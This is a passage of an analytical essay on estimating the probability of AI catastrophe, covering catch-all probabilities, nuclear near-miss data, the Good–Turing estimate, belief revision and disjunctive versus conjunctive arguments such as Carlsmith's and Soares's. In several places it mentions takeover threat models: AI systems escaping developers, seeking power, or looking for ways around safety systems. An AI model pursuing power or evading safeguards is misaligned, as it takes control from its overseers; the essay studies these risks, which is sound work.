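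The share of events that models miss can differ greatly from the share of risk they miss. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* lists 157 precursors for the ten years to 2012. Only eight had a chance of core damage of at least one in 10,000, and the NRC notes that such events affect the total risk much more than the number of precursors does. If the models missed 30% of the precursors, those might hold 2% of the risk if all were minor, but could hold well over half if they included several of the worst. Actual harm is even more concentrated. By Wheatley and colleagues' rough estimates, three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) account for about 80% of the cost of all 870 civilian events in their database.

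The NRC also has some reassuring evidence. It added up the chances of core damage from all 157 precursors and divided by the number of years of reactor operation. The result was on the order of one in 100,000 per reactor per year, which agrees with the plant models. If the models had been missing most of the risk, the figure from real events should have been noticeably higher. However, the NRC compared the two only to the nearest factor of ten. It also used the same general kind of model to calculate how close each event had come to core damage, so the comparison could have missed a mistake common to all the models.

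The NRC also found that none of the events it reviewed that year revealed a gap in the industry's standard for risk modelling. This is consistent with the 30%, because a particular plant's model can leave out something the standard requires.

Even the list of near misses was incomplete for years. Until about 2000, the NRC screened out many faults that would have mattered only in a fire, flood, earthquake or tornado. To compare later years with earlier ones, it had to set aside 23 precursors that the old rules would have excluded. Some faults also go unnoticed for a long time. In the ten years to 2012, 27% of the precursors involved a fault that was at least a decade old.

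### What experts tend to overlook

Slovic and colleagues collected six common reasons experts miss or misjudge a path to disaster. The last column of the table below adds invented parallels for AI.

| What experts overlook | Example | Possible AI parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at Three Mile Island misdiagnosed the problem | Staff dismiss a correct warning about a model |
| Limits of current science | Farmers used the pesticide DDT widely before anyone had considered its side effects | A new training method changes models in ways nobody has studied |
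| How the parts of a system interact | Loss of pressure in a DC-10's cargo hold destroyed the aircraft's controls | Two automated systems, each safe alone, destabilise a power grid |
| Slow, cumulative effects | Scientists were slow to discover the damage from acid rain | Many small harms leave a society unable to recover from a shock |
| Reactions to safety measures | Dams and levees encourage people to build on flood plains | People stop checking a model's work because it has passed a safety test |
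| Common causes | One fire damaged five cooling systems at Browns Ferry | Thousands of products share a flaw because they run on the same model |

An author can check a draft list of AI scenarios against these six rows to see what is missing under each. This can reveal gaps, though it can't prove that the list is complete. Checking the fourth row, on slow and cumulative effects, would have revealed a gap in many lists of AI catastrophes.

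### AI scenarios described late

In most early accounts, as in the 2021 survey's "Superintelligence" scenario, an AI catastrophe is sudden. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* type and contrasts it with an *accumulative* type, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Each disruption is survivable, but together they weaken institutions, markets and people's trust in one another. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread between systems and cause a collapse from which civilisation can't recover.

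Gradual disempowerment, an idea that became prominent in 2025, would also happen slowly but doesn't require a collapse. Governments and companies depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things, which gives people some influence over them. As AI takes over these roles, that influence could fade until people can't regain it, even if no AI system ever rebels.

Researchers had written for years about the disinformation, surveillance and automation in these two scenarios, but as Kasirzadeh observes, they usually treated such social harms as a separate subject from existential risk. Lists of catastrophes left out the combination of these harms because no single one was bad enough to include.

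The 2021 survey's categories could cover both gradual disempowerment and accumulative collapse. Its scenario about AI systems with easy-to-measure goals overlaps with gradual disempowerment because it also ends with humanity permanently losing influence. But that scenario requires AI systems to pursue the wrong goals, and people could lose their influence even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. A respondent in 2020 who had foreseen that kind of disempowerment, or an accumulative collapse, would probably have put it under "other scenarios".

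Some lists have excluded scenarios even from the catch-all. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, counts only a decisive moment as a catastrophe, not a series of events that are disastrous only when added together. A forecaster who follows this definition has to leave out accumulative collapse, because a catch-all contains only unlisted ways of reaching the outcome in question. Ana's definition has a similar problem. It requires at least a billion deaths, so a future in which everyone lives comfortably but has no say in anything belongs to her 75% for "no catastrophe". Her rule of counting each history under the event that set it off also works badly for accumulative collapse, because she would count forty years of decay as "war" if the final shock were a small war.

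Whether a scenario is new also depends on how vague the old list was. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler raised the possibility of machines dominating humanity, a category broad enough to include gradual disempowerment and almost every story of AI takeover since. It is more useful to ask whether the safeguards against the listed scenario would also work against the new one. Testing AI systems for deception and being able to shut them down are sensible precautions against a rebellion, but they would do little against gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over control willingly and have strong economic reasons not to take it back. The operators' mistake at Three Mile Island was similar, because it fell within a broad category that people had already considered but had not prepared for in a way that addressed this mistake.

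A forecaster who learns of such a scenario need not become more pessimistic overall. If Ana had kept 5% for unlisted catastrophes and now gives accumulative collapse 2%, she can lower the catch-all to 3% and leave her total at 25%. She should raise the total only if she decides that her catch-all was too small or her definition too narrow. Late discovery does not make a scenario likely, either. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulative collapse is a serious possibility but does not estimate its probability.

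### Why the omission rates don't carry over to AI

Neither the students' 16% nor the nuclear industry's 30% is suitable for correcting a list of AI scenarios. A garage can count the cars that won't start and record the reasons. Dam engineers know that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, so they have a total to compare with their lists of causes. But AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind in these forecasts, so nobody can work out what fraction of such catastrophes the lists miss.

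Near misses are also harder to use for AI than for nuclear reactors. Core damage is a definite physical event, and engineers broadly agree on the steps that lead to it, so they can estimate how close a stuck valve came to causing it. Researchers who disagree about whether a slow loss of influence is a catastrophe can't agree on what would count as a near miss. Reactors change slowly enough that a fault at one plant is a reason to inspect similar plants for decades afterwards, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. A criminal using AI or a misaligned AI system might also look for ways around safety systems, which a reactor doesn't do.

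AI lists may miss more than reactor models do, because one writer or a small team produces most of them, without blueprints or an operating record to work from. But they may also miss less, because their categories are much broader. "Misuse" includes every harmful thing that anyone might deliberately do with AI, so few surprises of that kind would fall outside it, though many could still defeat the precautions people had taken.

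## Estimating the probability of an outcome nobody has listed

Ana gave a 5% probability to AI catastrophes missing from her list, but she had no record of past catastrophes to base that number on. Statisticians, engineers and philosophers have all studied how to choose a probability for something nobody has described, and when to change it. Most of their methods need information that AI forecasters lack, but they can still reveal inconsistencies in a forecaster's numbers.

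### Updating the catch-all on new evidence

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for updating probabilities in response to evidence. A forecaster multiplies each case's probability by its *likelihood*, the chance of seeing that evidence if the case were true, then scales the results to total 100%.

Assuming a catastrophe happens, Ana gives each of her five named scenarios a 16% chance and the catch-all a 20% chance. Suppose new tests find that AI models often hide what they are doing from their developers. Ana thinks this finding had a 60% chance in a world heading for takeover and a 30% chance in a world heading for any of her other four scenarios. To update, she also needs the finding's chance in a world heading for a catastrophe that nobody has described.

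| Likelihood Ana assumes for the catch-all | Takeover | War | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the finding) | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| 10% | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| 36% | 27% | 13% | 20% |
| 90% | 21% | 10% | 38% |

Leaving the catch-all at 20% amounts to assuming a likelihood of 36%, the average for the named scenarios.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this problem had no solution. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, he took the term "catchall hypothesis" from the philosopher Abner Shimony and pointed out that it covers every hypothesis scientists have dismissed or not yet thought of. The catchall's likelihood is an average over all these hypotheses, some of which would make the evidence certain and others very unlikely, and estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science. The statistician G. A. Barnard had made a related objection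 in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities total 100% only if they cover all the possibilities, and Barnard denied that anyone can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

Salmon's way around the problem was to compare two named hypotheses with each other:

P(T₁ given E) / P(T₂ given E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E given T₁) / P(E given T₂)]

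Here T₁ and T₂ are the hypotheses and E is the evidence. The catch-all doesn't appear in the formula, so the finding makes takeover twice as likely as war whatever Ana assumes about the catch-all. That ratio may be enough for a physicist choosing between two theories of light, but Ana also wants to know how likely takeover is, and she still needs the catch-all to work that out.

### Unconceived alternatives

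A record of past omissions might at least suggest whether a catch-all should be large or small. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford looked for such a record in the history of science. He found that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had when the evidence supported equally well a very different theory that nobody had thought of yet. Mechanics moved from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to modern physics in this way. Stanford concludes that today's best theories probably also have equally good rivals that nobody has thought of.

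His most detailed examples come from biology. Charles Darwin, for instance, assumed that parents' features directly cause the similar features of their offspring. He did not consider that the same inherited material might cause both.

Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that such examples don't support the conclusion. Darwin was only one person, and a large community of scientists may eventually find the alternatives that each member misses. The sample is also biased. Stanford studied successive theories of the same phenomena, and from today's point of view all but one of these must be false, so it is no surprise that later theories replaced them. If each subject has only a few plausible theories, every discovery leaves fewer to find, and past mistakes are a sign of progress. But Ruhmkorff concedes that nobody has shown that unconceived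 alternatives are unlikely.

The same disagreement could arise over AI scenarios that became prominent late, such as accumulative collapse and gradual disempowerment. Someone who reasons like Stanford would expect many more, while someone who thinks plausible scenarios are scarce would say that two of the main scenarios in the catch-all have now been listed, so less remains in it. The discoveries alone don't show which view is right, but there is a reason to expect more surprises with AI than with heredity. The basic mechanism of heredity stayed the same while biologists looked for it, whereas new AI systems and new uses for them create possibilities that did not exist when earlier authors wrote their lists.

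### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians can estimate the probability of the unseen if they have a random sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts, while trying to break the German Enigma cipher. Their estimate is remarkably simple:

probability that the next observation is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

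To see why it works, suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds. Any of them could have come last, and that bird would have been a new species only if no other bird on the list belonged to its species. If ten species appear once each, then ten of the 100 birds would have been new had they come last, so the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 10%.

Suppose that 75 experts each describe one way in which AI might cause a catastrophe. An analyst sorts 60 of the descriptions into common types, such as takeover and war, and finds that the other 15 each describe something nobody else mentioned. The Good–Turing estimate for unmentioned types is 15/75, or 20%. The results in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) imply that the typical error with a sample of this size is at most about nine percentage points.

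This 20% estimates the chance that a 76th expert would describe a type of scenario that none of the first 75 had mentioned. A survey team could use it to decide whether to keep asking people. It does not estimate the probability of the catch-all, although the median respondent in the 2021 survey gave "other scenarios" the same share. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) sets out the method's assumption that the observations are independent draws from the population in question. To estimate the chance that a real AI catastrophe would be of an unmentioned type, the analyst would therefore need a random sample of real AI catastrophes.

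Experts draw on what they have read and on each other, so their descriptions are a sample of what experts imagine. If all 75 had read the same few books and described the same five scenarios, no type would appear only once and the estimate would be 0%. If the analyst instead asked 75 novelists and each invented a different scenario, the estimate would be 100%, even though the chance of a surprising catastrophe would be the same in both cases.

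The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts descriptions into types. Suppose two of the 15 unusual descriptions involve failed attempts to control the weather, one by a company and one by an army. Treating them as one type leaves 13 types with a single mention, and the estimate falls to 17%. Splitting a scenario causes a similar problem for the effective number of scenarios.

Even a proper sample only lets us estimate the total probability of all the unseen types, not how that total divides among them. When the total is very small, the estimate's error can also be large relative to it. If one in 1,000 accidents is of a rare type and all the others are of one common type, a sample of 75 will usually contain only the common type, and the estimate for the rare one will be zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions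 about how common the types are, no method can guarantee a small relative error, even with ever larger samples.

A record of smaller AI incidents would be the closest thing to a usable sample. The share of incident types seen only once could help predict how likely the next incident is to be of a new type. This assumes that AI systems and their uses stay much the same, but they do change. A catastrophe may also have causes that minor incidents don't.

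### Engineering models with a share for unknown causes

Engineers often know roughly how often similar machines fail, even when they can't list every cause. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, used this knowledge to estimate the risk missing from a model. At NASA, early risk models of the Space Shuttle had captured only a small fraction of the danger that later became apparent. The models estimated the probability of failure from known causes accurately enough, but people treated that estimate as the total probability of failure.

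The method starts with a belief about the total risk that doesn't come from the model. For example, the failure rate of launch vehicles has never fallen much below one in 200 launches, so an engineer should doubt any calculation that puts a new rocket below one in 500. The total risk is related to its known and unknown parts by

total = known + unknown − (known × unknown)

The subtraction prevents double counting when both kinds of cause are present. It assumes that the two are independent. Rearranging gives the part due to unknown causes:

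unknown = (total − known) / (1 − known)

The engineer also estimates the model's *completeness*, the fraction of the total risk that it includes, and then treats the model's result as evidence about the total. If a model gives a 10% risk and usually includes about a third of the total, the total is probably around 30%.

Everett and Dezfuli illustrated the method with invented numbers. They represented the uncertainty in each input with a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The updated total comes from their conference slides.

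| Quantity | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk, before using the model | beta(6, 14) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Risk from known causes, according to the model | beta(3.5, 32) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Completeness of the model | beta(6, 14) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Total risk, after using the model | about beta(11, 23) | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Risk from unknown causes | about beta(7.9, 27) | 0.23 | 0.07 |

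Dividing the model's result of 0.10 by its completeness of 0.30 gives an estimated total of about 0.33. The updated total of 0.32 lies between this estimate and the engineer's earlier belief of 0.30. A manager who accepts risks of up to 20% would approve the machine after seeing only the model's 10%, but should reject it after seeing the 32%.

The figure for unknown causes is based on the total from before the update. Putting the means into the formula gives (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.22, and the full calculation gives 0.23. With the updated total of 0.32, the formula would give about 0.24. To calculate the spread, Everett and Dezfuli assumed that the known and unknown risks are high or low together, as they might be if both depend on how well an organisation manages safety.

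The update depends on another debatable choice, which is to treat the model's result as 100 separate observations. This in effect fixes the known risk at very nearly 10%, and the paper gives no reason for choosing 100. For AI, though, the greatest weakness is the completeness figure. Salmon's difficulty remains, because estimating how much of the risk a model captures requires some idea of how much it misses. Everett and Dezfuli could take 0.30 from NASA's guidelines for new systems that engineers develop under time pressure, but there are no such guidelines for lists of AI catastrophes.

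Ana can still use the method to check her own numbers. Her named scenarios total 20%, so her overall 25% implies that her list covers 80% of the risk. If she thinks her list is only half complete, she should raise the total to 40%. If she refuses to go above 25%, she has to lower her named scenarios or trust her list more. (Her cases don't overlap, so she can find the catch-all by simple subtraction.)

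The method also lets experience change the estimate for unknown causes. A long run of successful flights makes it less likely that a rocket has a serious undiscovered flaw, though it hardly changes the calculated risk of a known valve failure. Similarly, years without an AI catastrophe are evidence that AI systems like those already in use have no such flaw, but they are much weaker evidence about more capable systems.

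### When someone thinks of a new scenario

Bayes' theorem applies when a forecaster learns something about possibilities already under consideration, but it doesn't cover what to do when a new possibility comes to mind. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this. The new case takes some probability from the old ones, but the ratios between the old cases stay the same:

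P(A) / P(B) before = P(A) / P(B) after

The five worlds on Metaculus include no catch-all. Suppose forecasters added a sixth world, in which a great war stops the development of AI, and gave it 10%. Under the rule, each of the other worlds would keep nine-tenths of its probability. Futurama would fall from 27.1% to 24.4% and Paperclipalypse from 16.5% to 14.9%, so Futurama would still be about 1.6 times as likely. The rule does not determine the 10%. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) tried to narrow this gap with a further assumption in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*.

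A list with a catch-all may already have some probability set aside for a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes how doctors who identify a new disease can move some probability to it from "some unknown disease" without changing their view of the known ones.

Suppose Ana hears a new scenario in which a government uses an AI-designed method to cool the planet, harvests fail around the world and more than a billion people starve. She gives it a probability of 2%. The table shows three ways she might adjust her other probabilities to include it.

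| Case | Before | Taken from the catch-all | Taken from "no catastrophe" | Taken from the catch-all, with a new view of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| War | 4% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Other three named scenarios | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Failed cooling | – | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Catch-all | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Total for catastrophe | 25% | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| No catastrophe | 75% | 75% | 73% | 73% |

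If Ana had never thought about AI and the climate, the 2% should come from her catch-all, as it would for accumulative collapse. But if she had already assumed that AI would solve climate change safely, she would have counted these histories under "no catastrophe". The 2% should then come from there, which raises her total probability of catastrophe to 27%.

Both changes keep takeover and war equally likely, as the rule requires. The rule also allows the total to rise, at least in the version that the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson discuss in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. That version applies only to simple statements such as "there is a war", not to negative ones such as "there is no catastrophe". If it also covered negative statements, nobody who thought of a new kind of catastrophe could become more worried overall.

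Steele and Stefánsson are doubtful about catch-alls in general, because defining "everything else" seems to require some idea of the full set of possibilities, including those a person can't describe. They accept that people can give probabilities to vague statements, but they don't think rationality clearly requires anyone to have a catch-all. Defining a catch-all is less of a problem for Ana than for a physicist wondering about unknown theories. She may not know which outcomes hers contains, but she could recognise one if it happened, because AI would play an essential part and at least a billion people would die.

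### When the old ratios should change

The rule does not hold in the last column of the table. While thinking about the cooling scenario, Ana realises that a country whose harvests fail might attack the country responsible. She raises the probability of war from 4% to 6%, so war is now one and a half times as likely as takeover.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that changes like this can be rational. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You hadn't thought of this, and it makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though you had already considered both.

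The same can happen when a person only divides existing possibilities more finely. Suppose someone expects a cinema to show a foreign-language film, either a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the language might be easy or difficult. The owner is simple-minded and would probably choose a film with easy language. If such films tend to be thrillers, a thriller is now more likely than before. Splitting "takeover" into sudden and gradual versions could similarly change how likely Ana thinks takeover is relative to war, even without the pull towards equal shares.

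Defenders of the rule could reply that the person in these examples first becomes aware of a new possibility, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then learns something from it, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because no new evidence arrives between the two steps. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. A person first works out how the set of possibilities has changed and then gives them probabilities, and Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can have a rule for the second.

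Updating in two steps helps a forecaster even if nobody's mind works that way. Ana can first move 2% from the catch-all to failed cooling, then add 2% to war and give her reason. A critic who accepts that failed cooling is possible but doubts it would lead to war can reject only the second change. If she published only the final column, readers couldn't tell whether she had discovered a new catastrophe, changed her mind about an old one, or both.

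A forecaster with little confidence in the original numbers may not want to preserve their ratios. Schipper (2025) shows that someone who is even slightly unsure of a set of probabilities may reasonably switch to a different set after becoming aware of something new. To an observer, this looks like breaking the rule. The typical respondent to the 2021 survey reported a confidence of only 2 out of 6, so a striking new scenario might have led many respondents to redo their estimates.

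None of these rules determines how much probability a new scenario deserves. Shimony, in *Vindication*, recommends giving any seriously proposed hypothesis enough initial probability that evidence could eventually lead people to accept it. He admits that "seriously proposed" is hard to define, but would count ideas that come from the kind of careful work that has produced good ones before, whether or not the people who propose them have credentials. This rules out giving a carefully argued AI scenario a probability of zero merely because it is unfamiliar, but it would allow either 2% or 0.02%.

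Ana can't keep taking 2% from her 5% catch-all for every new scenario, because after two she would have only 1% left. She could let it shrink if she thought people were running out of plausible catastrophes to describe. But if serious new scenarios kept appearing as often as before, 5% was probably too low, and she should refill the catch-all from "no catastrophe", raising her total probability of catastrophe.

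## Adding up many routes and multiplying many steps

Ana's cases don't overlap, so she can add up their probabilities to find the chance of a catastrophe. Most people who write about AI risk use looser lists, whose items can happen together or share a cause. Some make a *disjunctive argument* that disaster is likely because any one of many routes could lead to it. Others make a *conjunctive argument*, in which they list the things that would all have to go wrong and multiply their probabilities, which usually gives a small number. Of two well-known estimates of the risk from misaligned AI, the disjunctive one was over 90% and the conjunctive one was about 5%.

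### Any one of several routes

A disjunctive argument for an AI catastrophe needs four premises:

1. A catastrophe could come about by several routes.
2. Any one of them would be enough.
3. Each has a probability too large to ignore.
4. The routes don't all depend on the same thing, so if one is blocked, another may still be open.

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) mainly supports the first two. Sotala counted four ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over people and noted that several could happen together. For example, an AI system that had gradually gained a lot of power might later find a way to become far more powerful.

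A 2018 book chapter by Sotala extends the argument to five questions: how large an advantage the AI gets, when it turns against people, how it becomes dangerously capable, how it gains the freedom to act, and how many such systems there are. Each question has several answers. For instance, an AI system might escape from its developers, but they might also release it to make money or because they trust it, so a secure laboratory would not rule out a takeover. With three answers to each question, there would be 3⁵ = 243 different scenarios.

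Nearly all of the 243 routes to disaster require an AI system whose goals conflict with human ones, so they are not separate chances. If developers learned to give AI systems harmless goals reliably, they would block almost all of these routes at once. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides human extinction through AI into five pathways. States, other institutions, individuals or AI systems might kill everyone on purpose, or everyone might die without anyone intending it. Critch and Tsimerman call it tautological that humanity must prevent all five to survive. That would be just as true if each pathway had a one-in-a-billion chance, so the third premise needs separate evidence.

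A much stronger claim comes from So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. So8res is the username of Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI at over 90% within present lifetimes. People had told Soares that so many things would have to happen for AI to destroy the world that it was hard to see how anyone could be confident of it. Soares thinks they have it backwards, and that a long list of things must go right for humanity to survive:

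- The state of the world has to allow a good outcome. A leading organisation, for example, needs enough time to build a safe system before a less careful competitor builds an unsafe one.
- Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, which includes noticing every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it.
- The organisation that first builds AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

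Soares calls this a toy model and leaves out deliberate misuse. Some items can also make up for others, since a very good technical solution might save a badly run organisation.

A commenter called titotal pointed out that the argument also needs the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If it might fail, a mistake on Soares's list would not be enough to cause ruin. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. In the board game Go, a professional last beat the best AI only about a year after an AI first beat a professional. That is good evidence that AI can overtake people quickly, but weaker evidence about a conflict in which people control the electricity supply and can change the rules.

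### All of several steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known conjunctive estimate. It covers one kind of catastrophe by 2070, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently take control from humanity. This requires six conditions, and Carlsmith gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones held.

| Condition | Probability, given those above | Chance of getting this far | Chance of stopping here |
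|---|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 31% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7% |
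| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% | 8% |
| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to over 10%.

Small changes to the step probabilities are enough to explain such a revision. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would make the product 12%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 2%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own best guess also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

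Carlsmith says the product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen without all six conditions. For example, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as people misusing AI, so someone worried about AI in general would have to treat his 5% as one risk among several.

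### The same facts in either form

In an appendix, Carlsmith reverses his own argument. The catastrophe doesn't happen if *any* of the six conditions fails, so there are six ways to avoid it. The last column of the table gives their probabilities, which add up to 95%. A writer who wanted to reassure people could therefore present his numbers as a disjunctive argument for safety, with many seemingly independent ways for things to go well.

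Soares's argument can be reversed too. On his list, any one of several failures leads to ruin because survival requires several things to all go right. Every list of requirements for one outcome is also a list of routes to the opposite outcome, since missing any one requirement is enough. Choosing one form over the other adds no evidence. The gap between 5% and 90% comes from the probabilities Carlsmith and Soares would give to particular events, and from whether they think disaster or safety happens without special effort.

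Most real risks combine the two forms, with several routes that each have several steps. Suppose there are ten routes to a catastrophe, each with four steps, and each step has a 47% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Each route then has a probability of 0.47⁴, or about 5%. The overall probability of the catastrophe depends on how the ten routes are related.

### What ten routes of 5% add up to

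The probability that at least one route occurs can't be lower than the probability of the likeliest route, and it can't be higher than the sum of them all:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If ten routes to an outcome each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is between 5% and 50%. The upper limit is the sum of the routes' chances, or 100% if the sum is higher.

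| How the routes are related | Chance of at least one | Average number that occur, if any do | Added by the tenth route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 50% | 1 | 5 points |
| They are independent | 40% | 1.2 | 3.2 points |
| All need a shared condition | 19% | 2.6 | 0.4 points |
| They all happen together or not at all | 5% | 10 | 0 |

If the ten routes are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the chance of at least one is 40%. In the third row, every route depends on a shared condition, such as alignment research failing, which has a 20% chance. If that condition holds, each route has a 25% chance independently of the others. Each route's overall probability is still 20% × 25% = 5%, but the chance of at least one is 0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰), or 19%. If the condition doesn't hold, none of the routes can occur, so even with a thousand such routes, the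 chance of at least one could not exceed 20%.

The third column offers a way to estimate the total without working out correlations. In every row the expected number of routes that occur is ten times 5%, or 0.5, and

P(at least one) = sum of the probabilities / average number that occur, if any do

A forecaster who has little idea how strongly two AI scenarios are correlated may still be able to estimate how many of the ten would happen if one did. If the estimate is two, the total would be 25%.

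### Eighteen risks of 10%

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how much this matters for real forecasts. It is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran three rounds with 272 experts between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-designed weapons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030.

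18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new precautions. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power.

The probability that at least one of 18 such risks comes true depends partly on whether they are independent. If they were, and each had exactly a 10% chance, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. It would rise to 93% using the published figures for the five most severe risks and 5% for each of the six that fell below 10%. But if all the risks came true together or not at all, it would be only 21.5%.

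The research team warned against this sum because it had not asked for the probability of at least one catastrophe and thought the outcomes were probably correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, also says not to combine the figures into a single total.

A range still gives some information, though this one is too wide to be much use here. The 24 probabilities add up to at least 250%, so by the experts' figures an average of at least two and a half risks would cause a catastrophe. If a typical catastrophe counted under five of the 24 headings, the chance of at least one would be about 50%, and if it counted under ten, about 25%. Even these limits are approximate, because the rule holds for one person's probabilities or for averages over the same people, but the experts varied from risk to risk,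 with between 34 and 163 rating each one.

#### Overlapping categories

There are good reasons to expect one event to be counted several times. The study notes that a biological weapon made with AI's help plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". (Its supplement says the list was designed to have no overlaps, which is hard to reconcile with this.) Other headings describe causes rather than harms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines "competitive dynamics" as a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, and "governance failure" as rules that don't keep up with AI.

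Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a competitor, no regulator checks it, and a terrorist group uses it to make a pathogen that kills two million people. This one catastrophe fits all four headings, so four experts who each rated a different heading could all have been thinking of it.

#### What counted as a catastrophe

The experts used a scale covering ten kinds of harm. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, power failures across several countries, a global collapse of democracy or a global loss of privacy. The team admitted that these are not equally bad and that a permanent authoritarian government might rank with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

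The financial threshold is low. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, so one AI accident that costly would qualify. It is also unclear from the scale whether losses can add up over the five years. If they can, fraud costing $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion by 2030 without any single disaster. Pilot testers had found an earlier threshold of $10 billion too low because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

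These figures therefore can't be compared directly with forecasts of mass death. The team cites forecasting tournaments that produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for at least 800 million deaths by 2030. The study's 21.5% is about 60 times the top of that range, but one person could reasonably give a 20% chance to a $100 billion loss and a 0.1% chance to 800 million deaths. Real disagreement may explain some of the gap, since the study's experts specialise in AI risk, and those who volunteered may be unusually worried about it.

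#### The effect of precautions

The experts also rated the risks on the assumption that organisations and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The probability for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and all the risks were then between 5% and about 12%. On these ratings, how much precautions would reduce the chance of a catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap. If they overlap completely, the chance would nearly halve, to 12%. If they are independent, it would fall only from about 93% to about 80%, because so many smaller risks remain.

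### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics call the way conjunctive arguments go wrong the "multiple stage fallacy". An article of that name on Arbital, an explanatory website, describes a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which makes 0.5⁶, or about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two.

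A made-up example shows how 50% can be right for the first stage and still give the wrong overall probability. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is then exactly 50%. But his chance of passing all six is 11%, because if he is strong, he is strong at every stage. Once he has passed four, the chance that he is strong rises from 20% to 87%, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market estimate.

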